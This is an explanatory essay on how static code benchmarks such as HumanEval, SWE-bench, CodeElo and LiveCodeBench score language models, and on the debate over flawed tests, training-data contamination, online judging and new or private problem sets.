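# Static code benchmarks as a measure of reasoning in language models, and the fairness of offline test suites

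## How a code benchmark turns a program into a score

A code benchmark is a set of programming problems that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes programs. The model writes a program for each problem, a computer runs the program on stored tests, and the model's score is the share of problems it solves. Most well-known benchmarks are static, meaning that their problems and tests do not change after release, so researchers can compare results from different years. Many researchers also treat the scores as a measure of reasoning, because hard programming problems take some working out. Critics now doubt this interpretation for the strongest models because the problems have leaked into training data, the top scores are close together, tests sometimes give wrong results, and a pass rate doesn't show how the model arrived at its program.

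### One problem, from statement to verdict

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. The team wrote the problems by hand because their training data came from GitHub, a code-hosting site that already held solutions to many existing problems.

Problem 58 is typical. It gives the model the first line of a function, which sets the function's name and inputs, and a short description of the task, which is to return the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. The model writes the rest of the function. Because nobody knows in advance what a generated program will do, the evaluator runs it in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the machine. It then compares the program's outputs with the expected ones. For the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the right output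 is [2, 3]. The program passes only if it doesn't crash and every output matches.

A code benchmark scores a program only on its behaviour. Earlier work often scored a program by how closely its text resembled a reference solution, but programs with very different text can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones.

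Running the program is a better check, but its reliability depends on the tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines ChatGPT's answer to HumanEval problem 58. The program found the elements shared by two lists, sorted them, and then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that keeps no order. It passed the original tests because small numbers like 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out of a Python set in rising order. When Liu and colleagues supplied [6, 8, 1] as both lists, the output was out of order. ChatGPT's answer is a false positive, meaning a wrong program that passes the tests. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average, and Liu and colleagues raised that to about 764 in an extended version, HumanEval+.

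### Short functions, contest problems and repository tasks

HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) are the two well-known benchmarks made of short functions. Austin, Odena and colleagues built MBPP from 974 small Python tasks (*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, 2021). Each task comes with three tests, and the model sees all three in its prompt, so in principle it could write a function that just returns the three expected answers. Austin and colleagues checked for this and found that, with occasional exceptions, the programs also worked on further tests.

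Contest problems are harder. In a programming contest, people get perhaps five to ten problems and about three hours. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, print one called "Backspace", from the contest platform Codeforces. Someone types a string *s* one character at a time and may press Backspace in place of any character; the program must decide whether the string *t* can result. The strings can run to 100,000 characters and the program has two seconds. Trying every combination of key presses would give the right answer in theory and would never finish, so the contestant has to find an efficient method as well as a correct one. (A program that is too slow but passes anyway also counts as a false positive.)

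Codeforces grades submissions with an online judge, a server that runs each program on secret tests and returns a verdict. Benchmark builders usually cannot get the full tests, so they assemble an offline test suite, which the evaluator stores and runs.

- APPS, from Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, has 10,000 problems from several coding sites. Half of them are for testing, with 21.2 tests each on average.
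- CodeContests, which Li and colleagues released with their AlphaCode system, adds generated tests to those collected from the platforms.
- LiveCodeBench, from Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, attaches a release date to every problem, so that an evaluator can pick problems newer than a model's training data. It has about 17 tests per problem. Where a platform did not provide tests, the builders had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate inputs. They left out problems with several right answers, since grading those takes a checker, a separate program that decides whether an output is acceptable.

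In a repository task, the model gets a repository, which is the complete code of a software project, and an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or request for a feature. It must produce a patch, a list of changes to the code. Repositories in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) average 438,000 lines.

Jimenez and colleagues started with about 93,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) to 12 Python projects. They kept those that were accepted, resolved an issue, and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human-written change and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The human-written change is the task's reference fix, also called the gold patch.

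To grade a model, the evaluator restores the code to its state before the fix, applies the model's patch and runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass, which shows that the issue is gone. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and must still pass, which shows that the patch broke nothing; a typical task has about 51 of these. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, a survey from November 2026, describes the same rule and lists descendants of SWE-bench for Java, for issues that contain images and for longer tasks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks that software engineers screened for faults.

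The developers in these projects wrote tests for their own fix and did not have to allow for a different one. Contest problems mostly lack this weakness because their setters write tests for anyone's solution.

### From verdicts to pass@k

A language model asked twice for the same program will often write one correct version and one incorrect one, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. The usual measure is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all tests.

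The obvious way to measure it is to draw *k* programs and look, but that yields a bare yes or no per problem and the result jumps around from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* programs that pass, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* things out of *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* programs that contain only failures. Subtract it from 1 and what remains is the share with at least one success.

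Suppose a model writes 10 programs and 3 pass. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to pick five programs, and 21 of them include only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@k directly from the success rate is biased and gives a result that is too low on average. In this example, that method gives 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83.

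The benchmark score is the average over all problems, which can hide large differences between them. Chen and colleagues give the chance that a single program from their model Codex passes each of three HumanEval problems: 0.9 for adding one to each number in a list, 0.17 for summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for undoing a simple letter-shuffling code. The average is 0.36. With a hundred attempts at each problem, the average chance of at least one pass rises to about 0.80, although the chance on the third problem is still only 0.39. Across all of HumanEval, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred.

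Li and colleagues thought unlimited submissions were unrealistic for contests, where contestants lose points for wrong answers, so they had AlphaCode generate many programs, filter them using the example tests in the problem statement, and submit at most ten. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both the share of individual tests passed and the share of problems fully solved. On the easiest APPS problems, GPT-Neo passed about 15% of the tests but solved about 4% of the problems. Today's scores nearly always count only fully solved problems and allow one attempt at each (k = 1).

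### Wrong verdicts, leaked answers and full marks

False positives are most likely when few answers are possible. Some APPS problems have only two tests and a yes-or-no output, so a program can pass by luck. Hendrycks and colleagues read the 12 GPT-Neo programs that had passed problems with two tests and found that 8 were wrong. They report a false-positive rate below 1% because they divide those 8 by all 886 wrong programs on such problems, nearly all of which had failed the tests. Li and colleagues instead divide by the number of accepted programs, which is more useful for judging a score because only accepted programs count toward it. They found that 30 to 60% of accepted programs were wrong in earlier datasets, compared with 4% in CodeContests.

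A false negative is a correct program that the tests reject. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The developer who fixed the issue created a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check its behaviour. Jimenez and colleagues used a filter meant to remove such tasks, but it missed this one, and OpenAI's audit found many other faulty tasks. The grading software can also cause false negatives. *Beyond Final Code* (2025) describes a SWE-bench task on which eight systems passed every test but were all recorded as failures because of a bug that the maintainers have since fixed.

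Contamination is the presence of benchmark problems, solutions or tests in a model's training data. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received a task's identifier and a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It wrote out the two lines that the reference fix had added. Memory is the more likely explanation because the lines also cover a missing password, which the hint didn't mention, though a good programmer could have guessed the rest. Answer lookup is a separate problem, in which the model finds the published solution during the evaluation.

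A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near the top and can no longer be told apart, as has happened with HumanEval. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) devised a way to measure saturation and named HumanEval as a benchmark on which the top systems have near-identical scores. *AetherCode* (2025) had already reported scores above 90% for the best models on both HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a lead of one percentage point is less than two problems. Saturation can simply mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers still use the extended version, HumanEval+, for narrower jobs such as comparing ways of wording a prompt (*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, 2026).

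### Hidden does not mean secret

Papers on code benchmarks often call their tests "hidden", meaning that the model has no access to them while solving the problem. The word is misleading because the same tests may be on the open web.

During a SWE-bench evaluation, the model sees only the issue and the old code, and the tests are hidden from it. However, Jimenez and colleagues published every task in a file that anyone can download, including the tests and the reference fix, and both are also in the public history of the original project. AtCoder, one of the platforms LiveCodeBench draws on, also publishes the tests that its contestants could not see. MBPP's tests are public and are not hidden from the model during evaluation. Only tests that stay on a private server, as with an online judge, are inaccessible both before and during the evaluation. Hiding tests during an evaluation stops the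 model from fitting its program to them then, but does not affect what it already learned in training.

### Three senses of a fair comparison

People who call a benchmark unfair may mean quite different things.

They may mean that the models worked under different conditions, such as the number of attempts or the harness (the software, tools, permissions and limits within which a model is evaluated). *PythonSaga* (2024) notes that one widely used study drew 200 programs per problem from open models and 20 from models behind a paid interface. Chen's formula is unbiased for both sample sizes, so the difference favors neither group, but the smaller sample makes the paid models' scores noisier. In the first SWE-bench experiments, the files that needed editing fitted into ChatGPT-3.5's input on 58% of tasks and into Claude 2's on 96%. That could count as an unequal condition or just as a weakness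 of ChatGPT-3.5.

People who call a test suite unfair may mean that its verdicts are wrong. Fairness in this sense requires that every correct program pass and every incorrect one fail, whichever model wrote it. Testing every model under identical conditions does not guarantee this, because the tests themselves can be wrong.

People may also call a benchmark unfair because some models saw the problems in training. To avoid this, Jain and colleagues compare models only on problems released after every model's training cutoff. OpenAI compares the unfairness to some students seeing the exam questions in advance.

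A faulty test can also favor models that have already seen the original fix. A test that requires the name `get_annotation` rejects most correct solutions written without knowledge of the original fix, but a model that remembers the fix will pass.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Some would submit every program to the contest's own server, which runs the original tests on it. Others would replace the problems with new or private ones that cannot have been in any model's training data. Others would keep the fixed suites but repair their tests, because anyone can rerun them. The most sceptical would stop relying on pass rates as evidence of reasoning, however good the tests are.

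## The case for judging programs on the contest's own server

In early 2025, two research groups argued that evaluators should submit contest programs to the platform that ran the contest instead of grading them themselves. *CodeElo*, from Alibaba's Qwen team (QwenLM), appeared in January. In February, *ProBench* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to three platforms instead of one. Both groups wanted to measure reasoning and thought existing contest benchmarks did it badly because they graded programs badly.

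### What an offline suite lacks

Contest setters write many of their tests to defeat particular mistakes. Yang and colleagues give the example of problems about trees, which are networks without loops. Random trees tend to be shallow, so a careless program may handle them quickly. The setter therefore adds a tree that is one long chain and another in which a single point connects to all the rest. The careless program runs out of time on one or the other.

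Codeforces shows some of its test inputs, but it cuts the long ones short. In *Codehacks*, Hort and Moonen (2025) found 393,382 cases in which a Codeforces user had broken someone else's program with a well-chosen input. They had to discard 104,765 of these because part of the input was missing. Long inputs are often the ones that catch slow programs. Yang and colleagues say the substitute tests in offline suites often accept wrong programs, as Li and colleagues had found for earlier datasets.

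Without a checker, an offline suite can make the opposite error and reject a correct program. The CodeElo team estimated that about 30% of Codeforces problems need a checker. Yang and colleagues reprint a problem that shows why. Given a range of whole numbers and a number *G*, the program must find the two numbers in the range that are farthest apart and have *G* as their greatest common divisor. For the range 4 to 8 and *G* = 2, the pairs (4, 6) and (6, 8) are equally good. The setter added a rule that the pair with the smaller first number wins, so a simple comparison with the stored answer works. Without that rule, a suite that stored "4 6" would reject a correct program that printed "6 8".

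LiveCodeBench left such problems out, which avoids wrong verdicts but narrows what the benchmark covers. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a model to write the missing checkers for recent Codeforces problems and still excluded 111 problems as unverifiable. The share of problems that need custom checkers differs between contests. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) needed them for only 6 of 39 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO).

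Time limits are also hard to copy. The "Backspace" problem allows two seconds, but a program that takes three seconds on the contest's server might take one and a half on a newer machine, so an evaluator using that machine would accept a program that the contest rejects. On a machine that is old or busy with other jobs, some programs that the contest accepts would run over the limit. If two laboratories grade on different hardware, part of the gap between their scores may come from that difference.

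On the platform's server, all programs run in the same environment, but a program close to the limit can still pass on one run and fail on the next. When Deng and colleagues assembled a set of graded programs on their own judge, they ran the programs several times to make sure no verdict changed between acceptance and rejection.

### How online submission works

The evaluator gives the model the problem statement that human contestants saw, and the model writes a program. A script extracts the code from the model's answer and submits it to the platform, much as a person would through the website. The platform compiles the program, runs it on the secret tests, applies the checker if there is one, and returns a verdict such as "accepted", "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". The script stores the verdict, along with the running time, memory use and the number of the test the program failed,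 where the platform reports them.

Judging takes place after the contest has ended, but the model's program still has to pass the platform's own tests.

CodeElo has 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests held over six months of 2024, and allows a model eight submissions per problem. ProBench has 790 problems from contests held between July and December 2024. Of these, 446 are in English and come from Codeforces. The rest come from two Chinese platforms, Nowcoder (281) and Luogu (63). Yang and colleagues sampled eight C++ programs per problem from each of nine openly available models, for a total of 56,880 programs to submit.

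### Scores from early 2025, and where the programs failed

CodeElo rated 33 models on the scale that Codeforces uses for people. OpenAI's o1-mini came first with 1578 and Qwen's QwQ-32B-Preview second with 1261. No other model scored above 710.

ProBench's results look similar. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by three of its nine models. The last three columns are for one attempt and cover the 639 problems with a difficulty label.

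| Model | One attempt | Eight attempts | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 20.93 | 36.08 | 40.66 | 2.62 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.38 | 26.58 | 31.76 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 4.27 | 9.11 | 8.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

QwQ-32B-Preview is about a twentieth the size of DeepSeek-V3, and Yang and colleagues attribute its lead to training aimed at reasoning. But they tested only two models trained that way, and the other, the much smaller Skywork-o1, came eighth of nine.

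These scores are now out of date. Yang and colleagues expected ProBench to stay hard enough for reasoning models "for the foreseeable future", but this held for about a year. By February 2026, Zheng and colleagues had reported that Kimi K2, an open model, averaged a rating of about 2390 in Codeforces' hardest division, although they graded it on their own tests. Later in 2026, Deng and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, on the problems from that year's International Olympiad in Informatics. With a second model identifying likely faults, it passed the gold-medal threshold within the official submission limit.

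Yang and colleagues also used the verdicts to study which test each rejected Codeforces program failed first. About 62% of QwQ-32B-Preview's failures came on the first test, compared with more than 90% of Mixtral-8x22B's. They take a later failure as a sign of deeper reasoning, on the grounds that early tests check little more than whether the program performs the basic task, while later ones check special cases and speed.

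This is a reasonable rough guide, but the first test on Codeforces is normally the example printed in the problem statement. Most of QwQ-32B-Preview's failed programs therefore gave a wrong result on an example the model had been given. A harness that let the model run its code before submitting would have exposed those mistakes, so the figure depends partly on the harness.

They also sorted failures by type, counting compilation errors and crashes as code errors, and wrong answers and exceeded time or memory limits as reasoning errors. Code errors made up 18.72% of QwQ-32B-Preview's failures and a larger share for the smaller models. This sorting is imperfect, because faulty reasoning can crash a program, for example by making it read past the end of a list, and a mistyped variable can produce a wrong answer.

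On the easy problems, models did best at text manipulation and worst at dynamic programming, which requires finding a rule that builds the answer from the answers to smaller cases. Five of the models also wrote solutions in Java and Python, and their scores were within about two percentage points of their C++ scores. This result may not carry over to harder problems, where time limits are tighter and slower languages are at a greater disadvantage.

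### Turning a place in the standings into a rating

A pass rate depends on how hard the problems are, so it can't show how a model compares with people. CodeElo therefore works out where the model would have finished among the human contestants in each contest and converts that place into an Elo rating.

In the Elo system, the chance that a human with rating *rᵢ* beats a player with rating *r* is 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)). With equal ratings the chance is one half. A human rated 400 points lower wins about one time in eleven. Adding up these chances over all the humans gives the number of people who should finish ahead of the player, and the player's expected place is that number plus 1. If the model finished in place *m*, its rating is the *r* that solves

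m = 1 + Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

The sum gets smaller as *r* rises, so a computer can find the answer by repeatedly trying a value and halving the range that remains.

Suppose three humans rated 1200, 1500 and 1800 enter a contest and the model comes second of the four. The model's rating for this contest, *r*, is the value at which the humans' chances of beating it add up to 1, because one human finished ahead of it. At *r* = 1675 those chances are 0.06, 0.27 and 0.67 respectively, which add up to 1, so *r* is about 1675.

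The CodeElo paper prints the equation without the 1, and Zheng and colleagues repeat it in that form. Taken literally, it would rate the same model at about 1325. The omission must be a slip, because a sum of three probabilities can never reach 4, so the equation would have no solution for a model that came last of four. Codeforces' creator, posting as MikeMirzayanov (2015), published the platform's own method in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, which defines the expected place as the sum "plus one". The formula in that post also lacked the 1 until it was corrected in November 2015.

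Leaving out the 1 hardly matters for a model in the middle of a field of thousands, but it does matter near the top. Raising a rating by 120 points can at most halve the expected number of people ahead, so the omission lowers a second-placed model's rating by at least 120 points in any field. A rating program that inclusionAI published with its training system AReaL starts the sum at 1. But it also counts places from zero, so it enters second place as 1 and rates the model as if it had finished one place higher.

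A model that wins a contest outright has no finite rating under the correct equation, because no finite rating makes first place certain. inclusionAI's program stops searching at 100 points above the best human's rating. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, mentions the related problem that the best models now do so well in Codeforces' second division that ratings like CodeElo's may be statistical outliers.

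Codeforces changes ratings more gradually. It takes the geometric mean of a contestant's expected and actual places, finds the rating at which that mean would be the expected place, and moves the contestant's rating halfway to it. In the example, a contestant rated 1500 who came second would have had an expected place of 2.5 and would gain about 45 points, before a small correction against inflation. rng_58 (2017), in *Thoughts on Codeforces Rating System*, estimated that the latest contest accounts for roughly a quarter of a new rating. CodeElo has no earlier rating to start from, so it calculates a new one for each contest and averages them.

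Averaging is necessary because ratings from single contests vary widely. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports ratings for a 14-billion-parameter model over 51 Codeforces rounds. The model performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved nothing in eight attempts. If such swings are independent, averaging over CodeElo's 54 contests shrinks them by a factor of about seven. Zheng and colleagues used only eight contests to measure changes between runs, and one model's average still shifted by 349 points.

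The order of submissions also affects the rating, because Codeforces deducts points for each failure before the first success. Zheng and colleagues compared submitting a model's correct programs first with submitting them last, and the rating changed by up to 394 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* avoids choosing an order by averaging over all possible orders. If *k* of *N* programs are correct, the expected number of failures before the first success is (N − k)/(k + 1). With three correct programs out of eight, the expected number is 1.25, which means an expected deduction of 62.5 points at the usual 50 per failure.

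Speed is harder to deal with. On Codeforces, a problem is worth less the later a contestant solves it, whereas inclusionAI's program awards a model full points whenever it solves a problem, minus any deduction for failures. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) puts the advantage of assuming unlimited typing speed at 200 to 300 points. Its own ratings ignore time, because it estimates them from the difficulty of the problems a model solves. So even with perfect verdicts, a model's rating and a person's rating measure somewhat different things.

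### Official tests also accept wrong programs

The CodeElo team claimed zero false positives for online submission, and Yang and colleagues likewise wrote that online submission eliminates them. Both claims assume that the platform's verdict is correct, but the platforms themselves allow for errors. Codeforces, for example, lets contestants "hack" one another by submitting an input on which somebody else's accepted program fails.

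Hort and Moonen's 393,382 successful hacks come from 1,647 contests. The number overstates the problem, because in ordinary Codeforces rounds contestants hack programs that have passed only preliminary tests. Many of these programs would have failed the full tests later anyway.

Better evidence comes from AtCoder. *Who Judges the Judge*, a 2023 study cited by Hort and Moonen, ran 541,552 accepted programs for 939 AtCoder problems on additional random tests and found wrongly accepted programs for 43.1% of the problems. The share of accepted programs that are wrong could be far smaller, because each problem has almost 580 accepted programs on average and a single wrong one is enough for the problem to be counted.

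Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, collected faulty programs from the Universal Online Judge, another contest platform. Deng and colleagues reused the collection and counted 1,046 programs that had passed the platform's standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. They also trained a model to search for such inputs, and its inputs broke two programs that had passed the official USACO tests. A separate judge confirmed that the inputs were legal and that the programs failed on them.

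Official tests do make mistakes, though none of these studies gives a rate for programs written by models. Occasional false positives do little harm to the claim that a model would have placed above most contestants, because the humans' places also depend on the platform's verdicts. The conditions still differ slightly, as Hort and Moonen note, because human contestants' submissions could be hacked and AlphaCode's could not. An accepted verdict is strong evidence that a model's program is correct, but not proof. "Zero false positives" is true only in the sense that the benchmark never disagrees with the platform.

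### Depending on someone else's platform

Online submission works only as long as the platform permits it, and it is not clear that Codeforces does. *AetherCode* objects that Codeforces explicitly prohibits crawlers (automated scripts) on its judging interface, but Yang and colleagues write that they strictly followed the terms of use of all three platforms. A Codeforces rule that MikeMirzayanov announced in September 2024 restricts AI systems during contests but lets people use them for practice. That seems to allow a model to solve old problems, but it doesn't settle whether a script may submit thousands of solutions.

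Platforms can also tighten their rules at any time. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* extended a ban on generative AI to another series of its contests in October 2025 and also restricted internet searches. The change applies only to live contests, but a benchmark without its own tests would have no fallback if a platform restricted automated submissions after the contest.

The next difficulty is the number of submissions. Eight attempts at 387 problems for 33 models require up to 102,168 submissions, and repeating the evaluation to measure run-to-run variation would multiply that. According to *AetherCode*, limits on submission frequency slow down experiments, and Zheng and colleagues say that these limits rule out large-scale reproduction. Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveOIBench*, also list reliance on platforms as a weakness of current benchmarks. Yang and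 colleagues concede that their method is less convenient than offline grading. They left out small models without reasoning training, partly to keep very weak programs off the platforms.

Anyone who wants to repeat a CodeElo result through CodeElo's submission system must email a signed agreement to the team and wait for an access token. QwenLM says it requires this to comply with Codeforces' policies and prevent pointless mass submissions. The rating code is open, and users may write their own submission script, but they must then handle the platform's limits themselves.

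Deng and colleagues point out that an official judge usually returns a verdict or a score without the failing input. Even someone with access to the judge can therefore reproduce only its verdict. If a model's program fails test 37, an outsider often can't tell whether the program or the test is at fault. With an offline suite, anyone can inspect the test. The official judge is probably better than an offline suite, but it is harder to check.

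Later teams have mostly kept CodeElo's idea of a rating but dropped its submission method. Zheng and colleagues calculate ratings from 13,691 tests they run locally. *Step 3.5 Flash* grades 53 Codeforces problems offline, on tests its developers tried to make similar to the originals. *ICPC-Eval*, a 2025 benchmark built on university programming contests, supplies its own tests and a toolkit for running them. *LiveCodeBench Pro* is an exception and uses Codeforces' judge.

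Neither of the two original benchmarks shows much sign of continued development. The public repository of QwenLM's *CodeElo* had five commits, or saved changes, in March 2025 and still had five in July 2026, though some groups may still run the code privately. Yang and colleagues promised to release the complete ProBench and to add results for DeepSeek-R1, which had been too slow to test in time, but it is unclear whether they did either.

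## The case for new or private problems

A contest's own server accepts a correct program whether the model worked it out or remembered it. CodeElo's problems come from 2024, so a model trained since then may have read their solutions. Other researchers therefore worry less about how programs are judged than about where the problems come from. They consider a score evidence of reasoning only if the model cannot have seen the problem before. To ensure this, they use problems newer than the model's training data, keep problems secret, or generate new problems from old ones.

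### Problems newer than the model

In LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff, the date its training data end. If the developer has not published a cutoff, they use the model's release date. By August 2024 they had 612 problems and had tested 52 models.

The dates also help to check for contamination, because a model trained on the older problems should do worse on the newer ones. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the problems from May 2023 on LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and almost none of those from September 2023, the month the model was released. GPT-4o's scores on LeetCode problems fell in late 2023, around its training cutoff. Codestral, a model from the French company Mistral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

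Harder problems would poorly explain the lower scores on LeetCode's later problems. GPT-4-Turbo's and Mistral Large's scores showed no significant change over the same months, and the other models' scores fell at different times, close to each model's own cutoff or release date. The declines were also mostly confined to LeetCode. Every model's scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly level, so either the training data included AtCoder's solutions to a lesser extent or training on them had not helped.

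A simple before-and-after comparison can still mislead. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs, so none of the models could have memorised them. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, which auditors would normally take as a sign of leakage. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to a model knowing more about the world near its cutoff than about the world some months later. Programming depends less on current events, but a gradual rise in problem difficulty would produce the same pattern.

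One remedy they propose is to add a control model whose training data end before any of the problems appeared. If the control's score also falls, leakage cannot be the reason. Applied to code, the estimate is

leakage = (fall in the tested model's score) − (fall in the control's score)

Suppose the tested model's score falls from 60% on earlier problems to 40% on later ones, while the control's falls from 50% to 42% on the same problems. If the added difficulty of the later problems lowers both models' scores equally, it accounts for 8 points of the tested model's drop and leakage accounts for the other 12. A control that solves only 5% of the earlier problems cannot fall by 8 points, so a weak control makes leakage look larger than it is. Jain and colleagues' comparison with GPT-4-Turbo is an informal version of this check.

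Small samples are another difficulty. A two-month window in LiveCodeBench holds about 40 LeetCode problems. A model that solves half of such problems in the long run could easily score anywhere from 35% to 65% in one window, depending on which problems the contests happened to set. DeepSeek's fall is far too large for luck to explain, but a five-point lead over another model in one window would mean very little. Jain and colleagues reduce this difficulty by combining months and platforms when they compare models, but each model with a later cutoff still reduces the number of problems that are new to every model in the comparison.

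The method also needs a steady supply of new problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving generated code, reports that LiveCodeBench's latest release, version 6, has 1,055 problems and ends in April 2025. None of these problems is new to a model whose training data run past that month. LiveCodeBench Pro's last published set covers July to September 2025. Evaluators can still apply the method to newer contests themselves, and the repository benchmarks SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live are still adding tasks.

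Without new releases, LiveCodeBench has become a static benchmark. Two papers from September 2026, *USA* (2026) and *MAS-OPD* (2026), test models on version 6 and still describe the benchmark as continuously updated. *MAS-OPD* also calls it particularly suitable for testing models on recent, unseen problems, which is true only for models whose training data end before the problems begin.

### Problems kept secret

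If nobody has published a problem, its date doesn't matter. For *OIBench*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected 250 problems from coaches of Chinese university and school programming teams. The coaches had to write each problem or take it from their private collections, and an old problem with new numbers or wording did not count as original. Before releasing the set, the team searched the web to check that none of the problems was already online. The best model they tested, o4-mini-high, solved 36% of the problems, while models without reasoning training averaged under 4%.

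Zhu and colleagues also tested what a leak would do. They fine-tuned six models, meaning that they trained them further, on 10,000 ordinary examples. They then trained a second copy of each model on the same examples plus 100 held-out contest problems with official solutions. To compare the copies they used a risk score:

risk score = (score with leak − score without leak) / (1 − score without leak)

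The risk score is the share of a model's missing points that it gains from the leak. A model that went from 10% to 19% would have a risk score of 0.1, because it gained 9 of the 90 points it was missing. None of the six models scored above 0.01, and Zhu and colleagues concluded that the difficulty of the problems protects the benchmark.

That conclusion goes too far. The experiment shows that a small amount of training on such problems did not help, but a model that had memorised the solutions might do much better. In another experiment, they put an outline of the solution into the prompt, and an early version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 33% of the problems, up from 4%. A model that remembered the outlines from training would probably improve a good deal too.

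The question became practical in May 2025, when Zhu and colleagues published all of OIBench's problems, tests and solutions so that others could reproduce their results. Models trained since then could have seen this material in training, as they could have seen HumanEval.

*Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, has a public and a private leaderboard. The public one uses 235 problems from the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for school pupils. On these problems, o4-mini (high) scored 15.9% with one attempt. The team also runs every model submitted to the public leaderboard on the private one, and treats a large gap between the two results as a possible sign of overfitting.

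The private leaderboard uses problems from the 2024 ICPC World Finals, whose organisers had not released the official tests. The Huawei team wrote its own tests and kept them private, but the problems themselves are public, and a model may have been trained on discussions of them. The team's tests may also be weaker than the official ones. A World Finals usually has 10 to 14 problems, so a single problem changes the private score by 7 to 10 percentage points.

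For repository tasks, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, combine several degrees of secrecy. Their benchmark, which they built at the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks in three parts:

- The public part has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects.
- The held-out part has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source projects. The team keeps these tasks private so that it can check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones.
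- The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 private repositories that belonged to startups. The team publishes the scores but not the code.

All the open-source projects use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Deng, Da and colleagues argue that this discourages companies from training on the code. But anyone can still download it, so the protection depends on how cautious each developer is.

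SWE-Bench Pro is also meant to have harder tasks and fairer tests than SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. It excludes changes of ten lines or fewer, and its average reference fix is 107 lines across four files. Where the tests expect a particular function or class name, the task description gives it, which should prevent false negatives like the one in the pylint task.

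Scores on the commercial part are much lower. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 resolved 42.7% and 9.1%. Leakage of the public code could explain some of the gap, but so could the difficulty of the startups' code, which is the explanation Deng, Da and colleagues give. The held-out part would allow a better comparison because its tasks resemble the public ones. If public scores rose over the years and held-out scores did not, leakage or overfitting would be the likely reason.

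Outsiders have to trust that private tasks are sound. They can audit the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, but only Scale AI can check whether the tests for the commercial part reject correct patches. Private tasks are also hard to keep secret during testing, because many leading models run only on their developers' servers. An evaluator has to send the private code there and rely on the developer not to train on it.

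### Problems generated from old ones

A program that generates problems can supply new ones for every evaluation. *DyCodeEval* uses language models to change the story and setting of an existing problem while keeping its logic. It applies this method to two sets of problems and tests 18 models. Zhu and colleagues would have rejected such problems as unoriginal. A new story prevents a model from relying on memorised wording, but the model may still be able to use a memorised solution method.

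Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *UniCode*, change the logic as well. One of their examples starts from a standard exercise, finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. In the list 3, 1, 4, 5, one answer is 3, 4, 5. They vary such problems in five ways:

- They change the story, so that the list becomes a series of stock prices.
- They change a rule, for example by allowing equal numbers in the subsequence.
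- They raise the length of the list to 100,000, which makes the simplest method too slow.
- They add steps, for example by asking for a subsequence that rises and then falls.
- They combine techniques that human problem setters rarely put together.

Scores fell by an average of 31.2% between the original problems and the variants. Some models did well on variants with new stories, but all did much worse when the logic changed. The score for o4-mini fell by 37% on the variants with larger inputs, and Google's Gemma-3-27B solved only 1.3% of those with added steps.

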